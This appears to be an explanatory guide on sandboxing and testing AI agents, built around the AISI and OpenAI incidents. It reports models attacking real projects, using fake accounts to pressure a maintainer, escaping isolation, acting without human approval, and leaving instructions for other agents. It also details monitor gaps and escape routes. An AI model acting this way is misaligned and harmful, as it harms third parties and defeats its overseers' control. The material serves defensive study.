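The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how capable new models are at cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5's task in the test was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

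In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) describes the worst case as an attempt to plant malicious code in software that other people use (a supply-chain attack). The model submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model did this without escaping any containment. Opening an account, proposing a change and writing to a maintainer are ordinary online activities, and the policy allowed internet access. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts the case with OpenAI's agents, which found a way out of their containment, and with earlier tests at Anthropic and Meta, which were online by accident. He thinks the cases share one failure, which is that "they weren't being monitored."

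Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left AISI's task without an apparent solution, which AISI believes pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

CaMeL's fixed plans and Fides's labels might not have helped. The model itself came up with the attack while working on a trusted request, so the attack could have satisfied a rule that only trusted data may lead to an action. A simple egress allowlist limited to the simulated network would have blocked it. AISI no longer enables internet access by default, and it now says test environments must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves.

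*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later replayed the situation in simulations, and the results make it harder to rely on a model's own judgment. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model beforehand whether it understands its limits is therefore a weak test of whether it will stay within them.

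Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were particularly bad. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models detecting that they were in a test. In September, by contrast, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

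### Can finer policies close the gap?

One view is that most of this harm comes from crude policies. Allowing a whole website or the whole internet puts thousands of unneeded actions in *P*, and better tools can remove them. Results from Progent and COBRA support this view. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks (98%) across four published benchmarks.

Of the other 23 attacks, eight exploited things that COBRA doesn't try to cover, such as bugs in the software that connects tools. In 13, a malicious server received the same call as an honest one and did something different with it. The remaining two depended on the wording of a comment that the agent had permission to post. The attacks in these last two groups, 15 in total, did harm through permitted actions, and no rule about the visible request could have distinguished them from legitimate use.

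Testing a policy against a fixed list of attacks overstates its protection, as it does with models, because an attacker who knows the policy will use the 2% of attacks it misses.

Writing the finer policy can also introduce errors. Zingrillo and colleagues compared the limits that COBRA's planner generated for 30 test cases with limits they had written by hand. The planner got 28 right. Of the other two, one blocked something the user had authorised and one allowed something the user hadn't. In another test, the plan for commenting on a GitLab issue allowed reading `/{group}/{project}/-/issues/*` and posting to `/{group}/{project}/-/notes`. Unless the plan also specifies the group and project, those two rules permit the same leak as in the GitHub example.

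The opposing view is that useful work requires permissions broad enough to do harm, so safety has to depend partly on the model's own conduct. Software development is the clearest case. An agent that may edit source code can insert a hidden security hole, and that edit is the same action on the same file as a legitimate one. Limiting the agent to a fixed recipient, path or amount doesn't help when the danger is in the content. The same is true of an agent that answers customers or negotiates a price.

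The first view seems right for work with a few structured arguments. For example, the owner can restrict a bill-paying agent to known payees and a monthly limit. The agent may still pay the wrong bill, but *D(P)* is then an amount the owner has chosen. The second view seems right for writing code or prose, which is much of what people want from agents. A policy can limit who receives the text and what secrets the agent could put in it, but the safety of the text itself still depends on a trustworthy model or a careful reader.

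A policy and the model's own resistance to attacks also work better together. In Progent's tests, attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, because an attack had to both mislead the model and stay within the policy. But a model only tends to behave well, and the UK test shows how far it can depart from that tendency. The owner should therefore set *P* so that *D(P)* is tolerable even if the model behaves badly, and rely on the model's good behavior only to make that outcome rare.

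Sometimes the agent isn't useful under any such *P*. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and decided the possible damage was too great to release the model.

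## Testing a sandbox and judging whether it is strong enough

The worst-case damage *D(P)* is a limit only if the sandbox enforces the policy *P*. A proxy may be running with old rules, or one of the agent's tools may bypass it, and nobody will notice as long as the agent stays within the policy. The developer can check for these failures by attempting everything the policy forbids.

### A test procedure

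1. *Write down each forbidden outcome as something a test can observe.* "The agent must not leak secrets" is too vague, but a test can check whether a server outside GitHub receives the cloud key.
2. *Replace the model with a script that attempts the outcome directly*, as in CELLMATE's test. The script must run under the same account and settings as the agent's own commands. If some tools work outside the sandbox, the script has to call them through the agent's program.
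3. *Run the script once with the sandbox off*, using a fake key and a server the developer owns. If the attack fails even then, the script is broken, and a later refusal would prove nothing.
4. *Run it with the sandbox on, and check both the refusal and the log entry.* The entry should name the rule that refused the action. Without that check, a crashed server can look like a successful defence.
5. *Switch off one layer at a time and repeat*, wherever two layers are supposed to prevent the same outcome.
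6. *Give the real agent a set of ordinary tasks, with and without the sandbox.* Count how many it completes, how many legitimate actions the sandbox refuses, and how much longer the work takes.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* has a useful list of outcomes to start from. The security company advises treating an agent as an engineer would treat untrusted code, and its list covers data theft, public disclosure, movement to other machines, takeover of the host, stolen credentials, destruction and runaway spending. For the GitHub task, the tests might look like this:

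| Forbidden outcome | What the script tries | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the cloud key | Open the file by its path, then through a symbolic link | File rules |
| Data reaches an unlisted server | Connect through the proxy, connect without it, and look up an outside name | Proxy, closed network and missing resolver |
| Data leaves under a stranger's account | Send GitHub a request with a second account's token | Proxy, which discards the token |
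| The agent reads another issue | Request issue 213, then one in a private repository | Path rules |
| The agent posts twice | Send a second comment | Proxy's count |
| A program outside the sandbox runs the agent's code | Write to a hook | File rules |
| The agent runs up a large bill | Keep choosing harmless actions and never finish | A limit on steps or spending |

The last test would currently fail because none of the developer's policies limits spending. It is also easy to forget to test what an agent can do with the functions it is allowed to call. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent for gym reservations whose permissions specified which function it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Testing only forbidden functions would have missed this.

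Some harmful scripts, such as one that puts unpublished code in the first comment, will succeed because the policy permits them. The developer should record these as accepted risks or change the policy.

### Why a well-behaved model is a poor test

Showing the real agent a few hundred hostile pages and counting the successful attacks would be quicker, but it would test the model and the sandbox together. If *a* is the chance that the model attempts a forbidden action, and *s* is the chance that the sandbox lets an attempt through, an attack succeeds with probability *a* × *s*. A cautious model has a low *a*, so the count can be low even if the sandbox blocks nothing.

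Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports UK AI Security Institute figures that show how much *a* can vary. When the instructions didn't say whether the model could use the internet, it attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A sandbox tested on the second set would have faced only two attacks, so the test would have had the same weakness as WASP.

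OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports an even larger effect. In one cybersecurity test, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. These results are good reasons to use clear instructions, but they are not evidence about the sandbox. A model update or a successful injection can suddenly raise *a* without changing *s*.

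### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a tester draws *n* attacks at random from some large collection and the sandbox stops them all. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

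| Attacks tried, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |

The same formula applies to ordinary tasks. If the sandbox breaks none of 30 sample tasks, it may still break almost a tenth of similar tasks.

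The bound assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. Running one script 300 times against a fixed file rule counts as a single trial, because the kernel returns the same result each time. Three hundred rewordings of one injection aren't much more independent. The bound also covers only attacks like those in the collection, so a thousand failed attempts to read files don't show whether the sandbox stops attacks that use name lookups.

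For fixed rules, covering every route matters more than running many trials. Repeated trials are useful where chance plays a part, as it does with a model, a classifier, a person answering prompts, or two programs racing to use the same file. If an attack succeeds, the tester should fix the hole and restart the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested a different system.

Scripts also try only the escape routes the tester has thought of, but a capable model can search for others. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times but failed to escape a Firecracker microVM. The failure is encouraging but weak evidence that the microVM is strong enough, since a single failed trial is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. Trail of Bits says the model might have succeeded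 with more time.

Most teams should leave this kind of test to specialists. Both OpenAI's July incident and the UK AI Security Institute's began as tests of what models could do. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests afterwards, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

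### Running the sandbox from day to day

The enforcement points should write the logs, because they run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit what they store. The logs need to record permitted actions as well as refusals. In the theft from Cowork, an entry showing only the destination would have looked normal, but one that also identified the account would have shown that the upload used a stranger's key. The logs should leave out secrets, because otherwise an attacker could steal them from the logs.

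As Anthropic found with Cowork, a virtual machine makes some of this harder because it appears to a company's security software as one opaque process. Administrators can export event logs after the fact, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Monitoring software inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, but an agent that gained administrator rights there could presumably tamper with it, so it is safer to monitor the traffic that leaves the machine.

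Decoy secrets can reveal some problems that ordinary logs miss. For example, a developer can create a fake cloud key that raises an alarm whenever someone uses it. False alarms should be rare because the key has no legitimate use. An alarm from a key in the blocked home folder would show that the file rules had failed, while an alarm from a key in a folder the agent may read would show that the agent had strayed from its task. Attacks that don't use the key won't trigger an alarm, so the absence of alarms is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure.

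Updates have become more urgent because models can find known flaws and write attacks for them quickly. Trail of Bits now assumes that an older version of Linux is vulnerable if fixes reach it slowly. It also recommends limiting how long an agent runs and starting each job in a fresh environment, so that nothing carries over from earlier runs.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent from outside the sandbox, since a stop procedure that depends on a command inside it may not work when the agent controls the sandbox. A sensible order is to cut the network, revoke the agent's tokens, and then freeze the machine so that investigators can examine it. The developer should rehearse and time this procedure.

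Stopping an action must not depend on the agent waiting for an answer either. Socket reports that in a set of GPT-6 Astra runs, which the institute chose as likely to show the problem, the model tried to ask permission 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The enforcement point should keep refusing an action until someone approves it, however the agent interprets the reply.

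### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Models under evaluation got past isolation meant to keep them off the internet, starting from a shared service they were allowed to use. A month later, in August, OpenAI announced remedies designed on the assumption that an attacker may already control any single workload, service or machine.

OpenAI is limiting outbound connections from its research systems to a small set of approved destinations. Technical controls block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a cached copy of internet content. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own limits. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for signs of intrusion and unusual amounts of data.

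Risky code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster of machines have independent network controls, so a mistake in one set shouldn't weaken the other. OpenAI's work to isolate or replace the services that sandboxes share may be the most important change.

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in software, services and configuration, and it wants simulated attacks to run continuously. Automated probes will also check that the controls still work. This applies the scripted procedure on a much larger scale, and the models also look for attack routes that nobody has listed.

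*Monitoring.* The company is adding sensors on host machines, decoys, and controls that can stop every evaluation of a given type at once. It is also making wider use of monitors that read a model's written reasoning alongside its actions. By August, it required these monitors for all training and evaluation with tools when the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. If the staff paged about a severe alert can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. Even when this process works as intended, an agent could keep acting for about an hour after the monitor flags it. A pause at that point could interrupt an attack that takes days, but it would come far too late to prevent a leak. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

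According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would detect a new incident. OpenAI says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring of the kinds of behaviour involved, and the next incident may look different.

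### Old mistakes or outgrown boundaries

Security researchers disagree about whether the failure was an ordinary one that known practices can be expected to prevent, or a sign that models can escape such sandboxes once they are capable enough. If the second view is right, even a well-run company should expect escapes.

Much of the record supports the ordinary explanation. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team saw part of the behaviour in late May and did nothing about it. He adds that the company later rebuilt the affected server without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its operating system. According to OpenAI's own report, after an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Monitors that read the models' reasoning already existed but weren't running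 on these evaluations.

Docker's *17,600 Actions* matches each failure in the incident to a fairly ordinary control, such as separating read permission from write permission, limiting each credential to one operation, or looking for suspicious bursts of actions that seem harmless individually. Docker sells sandboxes, but none of these controls depends on its product.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's July announcement of the incident "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." His criticism concerns OpenAI's framing rather than sandbox design. That framing calls for caution because a company looks better if its model was unprecedentedly capable than if its staff overlooked a warning.

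The models also used flaws that nobody had reported, so no update could have fixed them in advance. The test by Trail of Bits also suggests that updates are not enough, since its ordinary virtual machine failed even after the tester had updated the software. Schneier (2026) endorsed the test's conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, a post that begins "It won't work". CoSAI also suggests that such cases are more than operational failures, because agents will probe their containers.

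Green notes that Anthropic and Google have had similar incidents. The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence than they first appear that models outgrow their boundaries, because a misconfiguration had left those models online with no boundary to outgrow.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the best recent measure of capability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. As recently as April, the institute reported the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

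Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The formula for zero failures, applied in reverse, gives the model a true success rate of at least 78% on that network, with 95% confidence.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start. The test also measured how well a model can attack a company network, not whether it can escape from a sandbox. But a sandbox usually connects to services on a network, so the result matters to anyone who relies on those services being hard to break into. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told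 organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Green also raises a problem that stronger isolation wouldn't solve. In a later passage of the essay, quoted by Willison, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared service, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Agents run by different people could do the same through email, Slack and shared documents, and an injection could then spread from one agent to the next like a computer worm. Testing sandboxes one at a time can't detect this, so a tester also needs to run two together, have a script in one leave a harmless note everywhere it can write, and check whether the other can read it.

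The July failure looks largely preventable, because OpenAI had several chances to stop it with tools it already owned. But known practices, as usually applied, still aren't good enough. Many organisations take weeks to install updates and don't review alerts until the next working day. That is adequate against attackers who are slow or expensive, but not against a model that can take over a well-defended network in an afternoon for $50.

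Later events haven't settled the question. Green reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September, after an agent used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. Name lookups are a well-known gap, so this counts as another ordinary mistake. But it happened a month after OpenAI announced its changes, when the company had strong reasons to be careful. If escapes continue once those changes are fully in place, the case that agents have outgrown their boundaries will be much stronger.

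### Matching the sandbox to the model

A hijacked agent is only as capable as the model that runs it, plus whatever help the attacker supplies. The right strength for a sandbox therefore depends on the model inside as well as on what the sandbox protects. These are reasonable starting points:

| Situation | Isolation | Testing and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| A public agent with its safeguards on, working on public code | Process sandbox or container, with a strict proxy | Scripts after each change to the policy, sandbox or agent |
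| The same agent near customer data or production keys | Virtual machine, brokered credentials and separate sessions | The same scripts, plus decoys and live alerts |
| A model skilled at cyberattacks, with safeguards off | Minimal virtual machine, two independent network layers and no direct or indirect internet access | Attacks by another strong model, constant monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown |

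The first arrangement is reasonable for the GitHub task, although it will seem too weak to anyone who has just read about Zero Energy. To escape, an attacker would have to get past the model's training, its safeguards and the sandbox, and the developer can keep valuable keys on another machine. The same arrangement would be a poor choice for a company whose agents all share one server.

A new model can make an old test result obsolete even if the sandbox hasn't changed. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been a poor predictor of how its successors performed. Any test in which a model searched for a way out therefore needs to be repeated with the new model. The scripts that test fixed rules don't depend on the model, so their results remain valid until the software changes.
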